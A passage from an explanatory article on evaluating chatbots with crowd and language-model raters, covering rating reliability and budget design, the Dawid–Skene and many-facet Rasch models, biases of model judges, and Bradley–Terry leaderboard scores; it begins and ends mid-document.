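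The response format also affects the ceiling for one rater, which rose to 0.99 when Anand had four language models choose between each system's reply and a fixed competitor's. The models disagreed far more about what score a reply deserved than about which reply was better. This test covered only 11 systems, and a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its reply came first.

### Spreading the work over more people

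In the 100 × 3 design, three people each rate 400 replies. Suppose instead that three new people judge each prompt, and that each of them rates all four chatbots' replies to it. Every rating of a chatbot now comes from a different person, so the formula also divides the 0.02 by items × raters:

relative error = 0.40 ÷ items + (0.02 + 0.60) ÷ (items × raters)

Reliability rises from 0.76 to 0.87 with 100 prompts and three ratings per reply, and from 0.63 to 0.92 with 300 prompts and one rating per reply. The 300-prompt design goes from worst to best because a rating on a new prompt now improves reliability more than a second rating of the same reply.

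Recruiting 300 people to rate four replies each would be expensive, but the organisers can get most of the benefit with far fewer. The system-by-rater error depends on the number of different raters. If 30 people each judge ten prompts, that error is 0.02 ÷ 30, or less than 0.001.

| Prompts × ratings per reply | Same raters throughout | 30 people, ten prompts each | New raters for every prompt |
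|---|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| 100 × 3 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| 60 × 5 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

Real ratings support collecting more items rather than more ratings per item. In *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) had professional translators assess machine translations of 181 documents, with three ratings of each translation. They drew many smaller evaluations from these ratings and checked, for each pair, whether all the significant differences between systems in one had the same direction in the other. For a fixed budget, rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. The raters were experts in a well-defined task, so a crowd with vaguer instructions might benefit more from second ratings.

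The same data show why one person should rate all the chatbots' replies to a prompt. Giving every system's version of a document to the same rater made the English–German rankings roughly twice as stable as assigning translations freely did. Under free assignment, a strict rater lowers the scores of whichever systems they happen to get. If the variance in raters' severity in the respect benchmark were 0.20 and a different three people rated each chatbot, severity would add 0.20 ÷ 3 = 0.067 to the error variance, more than the variance between the chatbots.

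Rater severity still affects whether a score meets a fixed standard, such as an average of at least 4, even when chatbots share the same raters. With three shared raters and the same severity variance, the typical error in one chatbot's score is 0.11 points when comparing chatbots but 0.28 points when judging against the fixed standard, before accounting for prompt difficulty. Adding prompts won't reduce the part of the error that comes from severity.

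If each reply gets only one rating, nobody can see whether raters agree. The organisers should therefore have several people rate a small shared set of replies, so that they can calculate agreement and spot careless raters.

### Different replies to the same prompt

A chatbot usually gives different replies to the same prompt because it chooses its words partly at random. One reply to the user in debt may be considerate and the next may lecture. The organisers can measure this variation directly by repeating the prompt as often as they like, because the chatbot can start each time with no memory of earlier attempts. People also vary between attempts, but psychologists can rarely measure this directly because a person remembers the first attempt.

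In the pilot, each chatbot gave one reply per prompt, so the system-by-item component of 0.40 mixes a chatbot's lasting strengths and weaknesses on particular prompts with chance variation between its replies. To separate them, the organisers can generate two replies to each prompt and have the same five people rate both. Suppose half the average squared difference between the two replies' average ratings is 0.27. If the residual is independent across ratings, it accounts for 0.60 ÷ 5 = 0.12 of this. The remaining 0.15 comes from the replies themselves, which leaves 0.40 − 0.15 = 0.25 for lasting strengths and weaknesses.

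When five raters judge the same reply, they all share its luck. The organisers can avoid this by generating five replies and giving a different one to each rater, which changes the first part of the error formula:

0.40 ÷ items becomes 0.25 ÷ items + 0.15 ÷ (items × raters)

The organisers pay for more computing but collect exactly the same number of ratings.

| Prompts × raters | Reliability, shared reply | Reliability, a different reply for each rater |
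|---|---|---|
| 300 × 1 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 100 × 3 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 60 × 5 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| 30 × 10 | 0.70 | 0.76 |

These figures assume that the same raters work throughout. The gain is largest where many people would otherwise have judged one reply, and it disappears with a single rater. But if raters see different replies, their disagreements may come from the replies rather than their opinions, so the shared set for checking agreement should use identical replies.

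*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives a formula for the variance of the average score on an automatically scored test. Collecting K answers to each question divides the variance between answers to the same question by K but leaves the variance between questions unchanged. In the paper's example, a second answer to each question cuts the total variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds.

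Miller warns against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, to remove the random variation in its answers. On a true-or-false test, the model would then always be right on a question it used to get right 60% of the time, and always wrong on one it used to get right 40% of the time. This removes the random variation, but in Miller's calculation it triples the variation between questions. The score would also describe a chatbot with different settings from the one people use.

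Estimates of the variation between replies differ widely by task. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) attributes 10.56% of the variance in originality and 33.70% of the variance in fluency (the number of ideas produced) to differences between one model's replies to the same prompt. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared models on the same maths and coding questions and found that variation between replies typically caused more error in the comparisons than the choice of questions did. On a coding test with 164 questions, averaging over many replies reduced the smallest detectable difference between two models from 8 percentage points to between 2 and 4.

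Whole-benchmark scores vary less, because chance differences between replies average out over many questions. In *Jais 3* (2026), a report on an Arabic-centred language model, almost 90% of results varied by less than one point over three runs. The largest variation, up to 4.2 points, was on a test with only 100 questions. None of these studies used crowd ratings of respect, so the organisers still need their own pilot.

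Anyone collecting repeated replies also needs to check that each reply is new. When Anand sent repeated requests to model raters, the service initially returned a stored copy of the first answer 99.8% of the time, which made the variation between replies look like zero.

### Simulations of crowd-labelled tests

Other researchers recommend far more raters per item than in the worked example. They studied benchmarks that use crowd labels as an answer key, and relied mainly on simulations because few datasets contain enough ratings per item.

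Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, fitted a simulation to seven datasets of numerical ratings. The simulation generates answers from a crowd and two AI models. Model A's answers to each item follow the same distribution as the crowd's. Model B's answers are slightly distorted, so A is better by design. The researchers looked for the fewest ratings a statistical test would need to detect A's advantage.

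Five to ten ratings per item were often too few. When the score was the average distance from the crowd's mean rating and distortion was at a medium level, 100 ratings per item was best on six of the seven datasets, with total budgets from 2,000 to 100,000 ratings. Five to ten were enough on the seventh, the Measuring Hate Speech data. In Homan and colleagues' results at the same level of distortion, 100 per item was also best on those six datasets when the score was the number of items on which each model came closer to the crowd, although they argue that this score should favour more items rather than more ratings per item.

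In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) extended the simulation to labels such as "toxic" and "not toxic". They fitted it to five datasets, including the DICES safety ratings, and tried budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, with 1 to 500 per item. The table compares two of their four scores when model B's answers are 70% the crowd's pattern and 30% noise. Accuracy is the share of items on which a model's most common answer matches the crowd's. Total variation compares the full split of answers, so it distinguishes a crowd divided 90 to 10 from one divided 60 to 40.

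| Dataset | Accuracy: smallest budget | Accuracy: ratings per item | Total variation: smallest budget | Total variation: ratings per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive comments, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Job tweets, point of view | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Job tweets, job changes | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

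At least one score needed no more than 1,000 ratings on every dataset. More than ten ratings per item worked best in 13 of the 20 combinations of dataset and score, but accuracy usually did best with one or two.

Some of these designs would make strange benchmarks because they cover so few items. A budget of 1,000 ratings with 120 per item covers about eight comments, and a budget of 250 with 240 per item covers one tweet. One tweet can be enough in the simulation because the pattern fitted to that dataset makes the tweets almost interchangeable. The recommended number of ratings per item also depends on the statistical goal. At the same budgets, one to eight ratings per item gave the narrowest confidence intervals for total variation.

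### When the same raters label many items

Both simulations treat the ratings of different items as independent, as if every item had new raters, but real crowd workers usually label many items. Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, studied this difference by resampling real ratings in which they could track each rater across items.

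In the toxicity dataset, the same people had labelled all 20 comments in a batch. The researchers first drew raters separately for every comment, ignoring this overlap. When they instead drew whole batches and kept the same raters throughout each one, the smallest number of ratings needed to separate the two models by accuracy rose from 500 to 2,500. One rating per comment worked best in both cases.

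The researchers tested only certain budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true requirement could have grown by anything from about two to ten times, rather than exactly five. *Forest vs Tree* made model B worse in a different way, so its 2,500 ratings are not directly comparable with these results.

The system-by-rater component in the worked example has a similar effect. When one person labels a whole batch, that person's habits affect all 20 labels. With one rating per comment, 2,500 ratings in batches of 20 involve only 125 draws of a rater, compared with 500 when the researchers drew a rater for each of 500 comments. Keeping track of raters also changed the recommended design for DICES, where every rater had judged every conversation. For a score based on the full split of labels, the best number of raters rose from 40 to 100, although the smallest sufficient budget stayed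 at 1,000 ratings.

### Why the recommendations differ

In the simulations, model B is a damaged copy of model A, so it is never truly better on any item, and a few items can be enough to show that it is worse. The chatbots in the worked example have different strengths. Suppose one chatbot's true score is 0.28 points above another's, a typical gap when the system variance is 0.04. With a system-by-item variance of 0.40 and normally distributed differences, the better chatbot would give the less respectful reply on about 38% of prompts. An organiser who tested eight prompts could easily pick the wrong chatbot, however many people rated each reply.

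A chatbot's average score can be precise even when the result for each reply is not, because errors on one reply offset errors on another. But total variation compares how the crowd's opinion splits on each item, and a single rating gives almost no information about that split. If 40% of people think a reply talks down to the user, the standard error of that percentage is about 15 points with ten raters and 5 points with 100.

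To rank chatbots by average respect, the organisers should therefore use many prompts, collect one to three ratings per reply and spread the work over a few dozen people. If they also want to show where people disagree, they can choose a small set of replies in advance and have 100 people rate each one. The extra ratings should not count towards the chatbots' averages, or those few prompts would dominate the ranking.

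## Separating the rater's severity from the thing rated

Spreading the work over a few dozen people makes the chatbots' scores more reliable, but each reply then gets its own small set of raters. If strict raters judge the loan prompt and lenient ones the email prompt, every chatbot will seem to be ruder to people in debt. Even if each rater judges all four chatbots, a comparison between prompts mixes the quality of the replies with the raters' severity, which is how much they generally require before choosing a higher category.

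### Ways to combine ratings

Suppose ten people rate two replies from 1 to 5. The first reply gets five 1s and five 5s, and the second gets ten 3s. Both average 3. A majority vote gives the second reply a 3 and produces a tie on the first. Only the full distribution shows that the first reply divided the raters.

None of these methods uses what the organisers know about the raters from their other answers. The last two methods in the table do.

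| Method | Result for each reply | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | One label | There is one right answer, and raters are equally accurate |
| Average | One number | The steps between categories are equal, and so is the raters' severity |
| Full distribution | The share of raters choosing each answer | The raters represent the population |
| Dawid–Skene model | The probability of each label | There is one right answer, and raters make independent mistakes |
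| Many-facet Rasch model | A position on a continuous scale | The ratings reflect one property, and each rater has one severity |

### Estimating error rates without an answer key

In *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, Dawid and Skene (1979) worked on patient records, where observers can record the same fact differently and nobody knows the true answer. We could calculate each observer's error rate if we knew the true answers, and we could work out the most probable answers if we knew the error rates. Dawid and Skene start with a guess and alternate between the two calculations.

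Suppose raters X, Y and Z judge whether each of 100 replies talks down to the user. All three agree on 47 replies. Y disagrees with the other two on 21, Z on another 21, and X on the remaining 11. To simplify the arithmetic, assume that half the replies talk down to the user and that each rater is as accurate on those replies as on the rest.

1. Take the majority's answers as a first guess. X matches them on 89 replies, and Y and Z match them on 79 each.
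2. Treat those percentages as accuracies and calculate how probable each answer is. When X disagrees with the other two, the weight for X being right is 0.89 × 0.21 × 0.21 = 0.039. The weight for Y and Z being right is 0.11 × 0.79 × 0.79 = 0.069. X therefore has a 0.039 ÷ 0.108 = 36% chance of being right.
3. Recalculate the accuracies, counting each answer in proportion to its probability. Y and Z fall to 75%, because outvoting X no longer counts fully in their favour.
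4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

| Round | X's accuracy | Y's and Z's accuracy | Chance that X is right when alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | 79% | 36% |
| 2 | 88% | 75% | 46% |
| 3 | 88% | 73% | 50% |
| 4 | 89% | 73% | 53% |
| Final | 95% | 70% | 78% |

Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure", and it takes many rounds here too. It works because X agrees with Y on 68 replies and with Z on 68, while Y and Z agree with each other on only 58. The simplest explanation is that X is more accurate than Y and Z. If the model's assumptions hold, its answers are right for 95% of the replies, compared with 89% for majority vote.

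The full model estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true answer. One rater might recognise 95% of condescending replies but also flag 30% of considerate ones. A "yes" from this rater multiplies the odds that a reply is condescending by about three, and a "no" divides them by 14. A majority vote would give both answers equal weight.

The model's estimates can be badly wrong when raters' mistakes are not independent. Suppose Y and Z are still right 70% of the time, but both copy their answers from the same chatbot. They always agree, so they outvote X on 32 replies. The model's best estimate is that Y and Z are 100% accurate and X is 68% accurate, which is almost the reverse of the truth.

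The same thing happens if Y and Z share an opinion instead of a chatbot. The model counts X's disagreement as error, so the model is suitable only for questions with a checkable answer.

### The many-facet Rasch model

The many-facet Rasch model has no right answer to find. It gives each reply a position on a continuous scale and estimates how severe each rater is. The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960 for people answering test questions, and John Michael Linacre set out the version with raters in 1989. For any two neighbouring categories, such as a 3 and a 4:

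log-odds of the next category up = object − question difficulty − rater severity − category threshold

The odds are the probability of the higher category divided by the probability of the lower one, and the log-odds are their natural logarithm. Log-odds of 0 mean that the two categories are equally likely. The unit is the logit, and all four terms use it:

- The object's position is how much of the property it has. For the chatbots, the object is a reply and the property is respect.
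- Question difficulty is how much of the property an object needs before raters tend to choose higher answers to that question.
- Rater severity is how much more of it this rater needs than the average rater.
- The category threshold is the extra step from one particular category to the next, for instance from 3 to 4.

Suppose a reply has a quality of 1.0, the question has a difficulty of 0.5 and the threshold is 0. For a lenient rater with severity −0.5, the log-odds are 1.0 − 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 = 1.0. The odds are e¹ = 2.72, so the probability of the higher category is 2.72 ÷ 3.72 = 73%. For a strict rater with severity +0.5, the log-odds are 0 and the probability is 50%. In the model, this difference is due entirely to the raters, since the reply is the same.

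Raters can differ widely in severity even after training. In the Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), Thomas Eckes analyses essays from a German-language exam. The 18 raters' severities ranged from −2.24 to 2.40 logits, a range about a third as wide as that of the examinees' abilities.

Averages hid some of these differences in severity. Two raters gave almost the same average grade, 3.45 and 3.48 on a scale from 2 to 5, but one had received stronger essays than the other. The model estimated that they would have averaged 3.15 and 3.94 on essays of equal quality. Agreement between raters could also be misleading, because the two harshest raters agreed closely with each other but gave much lower grades than their colleagues would have.

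The respect benchmark's organisers can make the same correction and report the rating that each reply would get from a rater of average severity, which keeps the scores on the familiar 1-to-5 scale.

### Linking raters through shared replies

Correcting for severity works only if raters score some of the same replies. Suppose one rater averages 3.0 on her 50 replies and another averages 3.8 on a different 50. He may be more lenient, or he may have received better replies, and no statistical model can separate the two explanations.

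If two raters score different replies, one rater's average may be 0.8 points lower because that rater is more severe, because the replies are worse, or both. Ratings of shared replies help separate the two. If the raters also score the same ten replies and average 3.2 and 3.7 on them, severity accounts for 0.5 of the 0.8-point gap, and the remaining 0.3 reflects the quality of the other replies. The Rasch model makes the same kind of calculation in logits. It can also compare two raters who share no replies, as long as a chain of other raters connects them. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, the scale rests on 70 reference comments with more than 200 ratings each.

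A rater also needs to give enough ratings for their severity to be estimated precisely. In the German exam, the standard error of a rater's severity was 0.15 logits with 204 ratings and 0.30 with 60. At that rate it would be about 0.7 with ten ratings, nearly as large as the difference between the lenient and strict raters in the worked example. A benchmark that asks each visitor for only a few ratings cannot correct well for each rater's severity.

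### Misfit

A single severity describes a rater well only if that rater is consistent. Misfit statistics measure how surprising each rating is under the model. They divide the squared difference between the actual and expected rating by the variance the model predicts.

In the worked example with two categories, the lenient rater has a 73% chance of choosing the higher one. If she does, the surprise is 0.27² ÷ (0.73 × 0.27) = 0.37. If she chooses the lower one, it is 0.73² ÷ (0.73 × 0.27) = 2.70. The average surprise over many ratings should be close to 1.

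The Council of Europe chapter gives Linacre's rule of thumb, which accepts averages between 0.5 and 1.5. A higher value suggests erratic ratings or an unusual way of using the scale. A lower value means the ratings vary too little, as when someone gives nearly everything a 3 or copies a partner. Neither proves that a rater is careless. Someone who is strict only about lecturing may fit the model poorly because it has no separate severity for lecturing.

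### Thresholds out of order

The thresholds normally rise from one category to the next, since a 5 should require more respect than a 4, but sometimes the estimates come out in a different order. Suppose a question has the answers "no", "partly" and "yes", and a reply sits exactly in the middle of the scale after the adjustments for difficulty and severity. Raters choose "partly" 58% of the time if the thresholds are −1 and +1, but only 16% of the time if they are +1 and −1, with the rest split evenly between "no" and "yes". In the second case, "partly" is not the most likely answer for any reply.

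Rasch specialists disagree about whether disordered thresholds are a fault. *The Validity of Polytomous Items in the Rasch Model* treats the order of the thresholds as evidence of whether a response scale works. But Linacre (1991), in *Step Disordering and Rasch-Thurstone Thresholds*, considers disorder "of no concern" if the scale makes conceptual sense. Adams, Wu and Wilson (2012), in *The Rasch Rating Model and the Disordered Threshold Controversy*, call the dispute considerable.

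Out-of-order thresholds show that few objects fall into the middle category, perhaps because it is too narrow or because raters cannot tell it from its neighbours. They are not evidence that raters think "partly" means more than "yes". A common remedy is to merge the middle category with one of its neighbours, but the organisers should check whether merging changes any conclusions, because a rarely used category may still carry useful information.

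### Should the data fit the model?

Statisticians usually change a model that fits the data badly, but followers of Rasch keep it. Sachdeva and Boudol explain that poor fit should instead lead researchers to examine the questions, the raters or the construct.

If the data fit the model, the comparison between two replies doesn't depend on which raters or questions the organisers used. This property is called invariance. For example, if two replies have qualities of 1.0 and 0.0 logits, their log-odds of getting the higher of two adjacent ratings differ by exactly 1.0 for any rater and any question, because the question's difficulty, the rater's severity and the threshold between the ratings cancel out.

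More flexible models don't have this property. They add a slope for each question, called its discrimination, which measures how sharply the question separates high objects from low ones. Suppose two yes-or-no questions have difficulty 0, one with a slope of 2 and the other with a slope of 0.5. A reply at +1 gets a "yes" 88% of the time on the steep question and 62% on the shallow one. For a reply at −1, the figures are 12% and 38%. The steep question is easier for respectful replies and harder for disrespectful ones, so the questions have no fixed order of difficulty.

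People who prefer flexible models answer that questions and raters do differ in this way. The Rasch model corrects for severity but otherwise gives a perceptive rater's answers no more weight than a guesser's. Removing whatever fits the model badly can also change what is being measured. If the question about leaving the decision to the user fits badly, dropping it would improve the fit statistics but narrow the meaning of respect. Critics also find the argument about thresholds circular, since the threshold estimates come from the model whose assumptions are in question.

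Invariance matters most to organisers who want to compare scores across years and crowds. Those who need only a single ranking can fit both kinds of model, and if the chatbots come out in the same order, the choice between the models makes no practical difference.

### Nine language models as hate speech raters

Organisers increasingly replace some or all of the crowd with model raters. In August 2026, Sachdeva and Boudol used the Rasch model to compare nine model raters, including Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, with the people who had rated the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. The nine models answered the ten questions about 5,990 comments and, separately, about the 70 reference comments.

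The researchers first built a scale from the models' answers alone. The comments fell in a similar order on this scale and the human one (a rank correlation of 0.916), but the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide lay further above the milder ones than on the human scale.

Next, the researchers fixed the comments and questions at their positions on the human scale and estimated only the models' severities and thresholds. A severe rater in this corpus is slow to call a comment hateful. All nine models were less severe than the median person, so they flagged hatefulness more readily. Severities ranged from −0.18 logits for GPT-5.4 to −1.27 for Llama 3.3 70B. That 1.09-logit difference makes Llama's odds of choosing the more hateful of two neighbouring answers about three times as high as GPT-5.4's. In a wider group of 33 models, the more capable ones tended to be more severe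 (a correlation of 0.52), which put them closer to people.

A single severity estimate for each model hides differences between questions. All nine models were especially likely to answer yes when asked directly whether a comment was hate speech, but they were generally less likely than expected to choose the higher answers on the gravest questions. For one comment about violence against disabled people, about 88% of both humans and models said it called for violence. 75% of the humans also said it called for mass killing, but only one of the nine models did. Sachdeva and Boudol suggest that models interpret the severe questions more literally and apply the general label more broadly, possibly because of their safety training.

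The models' thresholds were also out of order on those serious questions, even where the models agreed well. The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement coefficient, for people and models.

| Question | Alpha, people | Alpha, models | Models' thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.779 | 0.860 | In order |
| Respect | 0.810 | 0.874 | In order |
| Dehumanise | 0.553 | 0.723 | Out of order |
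| Violence | 0.697 | 0.758 | Out of order |
| Genocide | 0.640 | 0.547 | Out of order |

The models agreed on which comments were violent, with an alpha of 0.758, but their answers did not divide violence into five usable levels. An organiser who looked only at alpha would miss this. People had also struggled with the categories on these questions, so the problem may be the response scale more than the models.

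Reordering the questions to put genocide first and sentiment last also made most models more severe. The change was statistically significant for the four least capable models, whose odds of moving up a category fell by 24% to 46%.

The models' severity also varied with the group a comment targeted. In 82 of 126 combinations of model and group, it differed significantly from the model's usual severity. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than their usual severity would predict, and they generally rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted. For comments about Black people, the more capable models tended to give lower hatefulness ratings than predicted, and the less capable ones higher. Subtracting a model's overall severity does not correct any of these differences.

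The analysis covers mostly English comments, with one answer per model for each comment. Its human standard, the "median person," is the median of the American crowd workers who rated the corpus in 2019.

### Accurate rankings with different cut-offs

Researchers often validate a model rater by correlating its scores with people's. Correlation doesn't measure severity, because subtracting 100 points from every score leaves the correlation unchanged. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models mark 977 Brazilian school essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the most lenient model averaged 30 points above the human marks and the strictest averaged 189 points below them. On a separate set of English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the scale, while the models spread over 15% to 33% of it.

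When a score has a cut-off, the rater's severity can decide who passes. Lin (2026) tested this in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, using 189 recorded interviews. Lin combined 11 models with different instructions, answer formats and scoring rules to make 880 raters, then compared the raters' scores with a standard questionnaire the participants had completed. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores on the symptom questions, while stable differences between participants explained 10.5%.

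Two of the models ranked the participants almost equally well, but in their typical set-ups, one would have flagged 24% of people for possible depression and the other 80%. Even among raters that met a common accuracy standard, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants. The share of people flagged typically changed by 21 percentage points when the answer letters were reversed, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all".

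Lin then used 40 participants' questionnaire results to reset each rater's cut-off. Accuracy on the other participants rose from 61% to 75%, and disagreement halved to 20%. Most of the remaining disagreement came from raters ranking participants differently, which a new cut-off cannot change. The study used open models with at most 21 billion parameters and did not let them reason before answering, so larger current models may do better. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so we don't know whether they would have agreed more.

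Disagreement over how to rank the work can matter more than differences in severity. Song, Lee and Jiao (2025), in *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, compared two human raters with seven models on 120 pieces of Chinese writing by 30 students. The models varied less than the two people in average severity but more in how they ranked the students. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for people and 0.71 for models. Correcting for severity would have done little to close that gap.

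In the same study, a panel of one person and two models gave more reliable scores than a panel of three models. For emails, however, adding a second model to a panel of one person and one model lowered reliability, because the models then had two thirds of the weight. The study covered 30 students, two human raters and models no newer than early 2025, so its figures are a reason to run a pilot but don't show how reliable today's models are.

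### Why nine models are not nine people

An organiser might hope that a large panel of models would cancel out individual faults, as a crowd of people partly does. It can do so only if the models make different mistakes. When raters' errors have an average correlation of r, a standard formula gives the number of independent raters that would provide as much information:

effective raters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)

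*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven developers on judging whether one sentence follows from another. The answer key was the majority view of 100 people per item. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2 independent raters. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1 ÷ 0.391 ≈ 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent.

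People make correlated mistakes too, since some items mislead almost everyone. Kohli estimated that ten people would be equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent raters on the same kinds of task. Kohli based this estimate on answers drawn at random from the pool of 100, because the data did not allow individual raters to be followed.

The Dawid–Skene model did not correct the raters' shared errors, because models that make the same mistake look as though they are confirming each other. On the main dataset it was right on 70.7% of items, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. It did slightly better than the vote on another dataset, but neither method came close to the accuracy that nine independent raters would have reached.

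Choosing models from different companies may not make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 tended to make mistakes on the same items. Their error correlation was 0.56, which makes the three worth about 1.4 independent raters. Ten combinations of smaller open models and prompts were worth 3.5. The three leading models were still the better panel because they made few mistakes, and 93% of their majority votes were correct, compared with 60% for the small models.

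The effective number of raters measures how much extra evidence agreement provides, not how accurate the panel is. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used model raters to check product labels, found that 21 set-ups were worth about 2.6 independent votes, yet the panel beat every individual member. In Kohli's tests, the best single model matched or beat the panel. An organiser needs some human labels to find out whether their panel beats its best member.

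Ignoring shared errors also makes results look more certain than they are. If ten models vote on 100 pairs of replies, the organisers have 1,000 votes but only 100 pairs, so counting each pair once is safer than counting every vote separately. In one set of comparisons, Hossain and colleagues found a statistically significant winner 79% of the time when they counted every vote, and 52% when they counted each pair once.

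### Anchoring model raters to people

*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) finds that researchers usually justify model raters on four grounds: that they can stand in for people, judge competently, work at scale and save money. The paper argues that the use of model raters has spread faster than the evidence for these claims. Checking models against human ratings is difficult, partly because those ratings can be poor and partly because researchers change the task. In one well-known test of summaries, people saw five summaries together and rated them from 1 to 5, while later studies gave models other instructions and scales from 1 to 3 or 1 to 100.

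There is a strong case for using models to rate at scale, because they can complete designs that would be too much work for a human panel. Sunkavalli collected more than 100,000 responses, with every available model marking every essay at least three times. This design makes severity easy to estimate because all the raters mark the same essays.

Models can also mark very consistently. Nine of Sunkavalli's 12 models reached a reliability of 0.80 with a single mark per essay, meaning that the same model would give similar marks again. Repeating the request made the marks steadier still, but no closer to the human marks.

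Anchoring a model to human ratings removes much of its bias. For the respect benchmark, people and models could rate the same 100 replies. The organisers would then estimate each model's severity on the human scale, as Sachdeva and Boudol did, and adjust its ratings of the remaining replies. A small sample may provide most of the benefit. In Sunkavalli's data, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with ten human-marked essays, and to 160 with 100.

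Individual scores can still be wrong after the severity adjustment. Judged against the human marks, the strictest of the cheaper models wrongly failed 56% of all essays before the adjustment. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10% of all essays and wrongly passed 16%. A model with adjusted severity may be good enough for comparing averages over many replies, but these error rates are too high for deciding whether a particular reply is acceptable.

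An adjustment also applies only to the model version and task it was made for. Claude Sonnet 4.6 marked the essays 133 points lower than Sonnet 4.5 did, so an organiser who switched versions without checking would have reported a sharp decline in the pupils' writing. Having both versions mark the same 20 essays would usually be enough to detect four of the five version changes Sunkavalli studied, but detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

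Lin found a similar problem with new interviews. Subtracting the models' earlier bias reduced the typical share of people flagged from 51% to 23%, below the 34% measured with the questionnaire. The organisers should therefore collect new human ratings whenever the prompts or the type of reply change. They should also collect them about once a year, because people's standards shift and a model anchored to an old crowd will still reflect the old standards.

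## Turning votes into a ranking of systems

Votes largely avoid the problem of severity, because a strict voter is strict with both replies. But a system's win rate depends on its opponents, and organisers usually correct for this with the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Arena uses it because it is well proven, handles all the site's votes efficiently and is easy to extend.

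### From Luce's axiom to the Bradley–Terry model

In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed his choice axiom, which holds that the odds of choosing one option over another do not depend on which other options are available. If voters choose reply A twice as often as reply B when they see only those two, they should still do so when reply C is added.

The Bradley–Terry model follows in three steps:

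1. Suppose voters prefer A to B at odds of 2 to 1, and B to C at odds of 3 to 1. With all three replies on the screen, A would get twice as many votes as B, and B three times as many as C, so A would get six times as many as C.
2. By the axiom, taking B away leaves those odds unchanged. A therefore beats C at 6 to 1, even if nobody has ever compared the two directly.
3. The replies now have strengths of 6, 3 and 1, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the two strengths. A beats B 6 ÷ (6 + 3) = 67% of the time, and C 6 ÷ (6 + 1) = 86% of the time.

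Taking the logarithm of each strength gives a score, and the model becomes a subtraction:

log-odds that A beats B = score of A − score of B

This resembles the Rasch model, with the opponent in place of the question's difficulty.

Thurstone's theory of paired comparisons gives almost the same result. In his model, each reply makes an impression on the voter equal to its score plus a normally distributed random error, and the voter picks the reply with the stronger impression. If the errors instead follow the Gumbel distribution, which is slightly lopsided, the result is exactly the Bradley–Terry model. With suitable scaling, the two models' predictions never differ by more than about one percentage point, so the choice between them rarely matters. But Thurstone's model also allows the errors of two similar replies to be correlated.

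### Fitting the scores

Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed votes most probable. In this example, each pair of chatbots has 100 votes with a winner.

| Pair | Observed wins for the first | Wins predicted by the fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 62 |
| B against C | 60 | 62 |
| A against C | 75 | 73 |

The fitted scores are 0.49 for A, 0 for B and −0.49 for C. The predicted win totals equal the actual totals for all three systems, including 135 for A. The predictions for individual pairs don't match the results, because there are only two independent score differences to fit three results.

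Many people call these scores "Elo ratings", after the chess system that adjusts a player's rating after every game. *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models* (Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil, 2024) explains that a score updated vote by vote adapts to change but never settles on a fixed value. That suits chess players, whose skill changes, but a fixed version of an AI system stays the same, so it makes more sense to fit all its votes together.

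The points on a leaderboard do come from chess. Organisers multiply the scores by 400 ÷ ln 10, or about 174, so that a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1:

chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−lead ÷ 400))

| Lead in points | Expected share of votes with a winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51.4% |
| 50 | 57.1% |
| 100 | 64.0% |
| 200 | 76.0% |
| 400 | 90.9% |

Only differences between scores have meaning, so the organisers have to fix one model's score to set the scale. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (Huang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that Arena set Mixtral 8x7B, an old open model, at 1,114.

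### How many votes a 10-point lead needs

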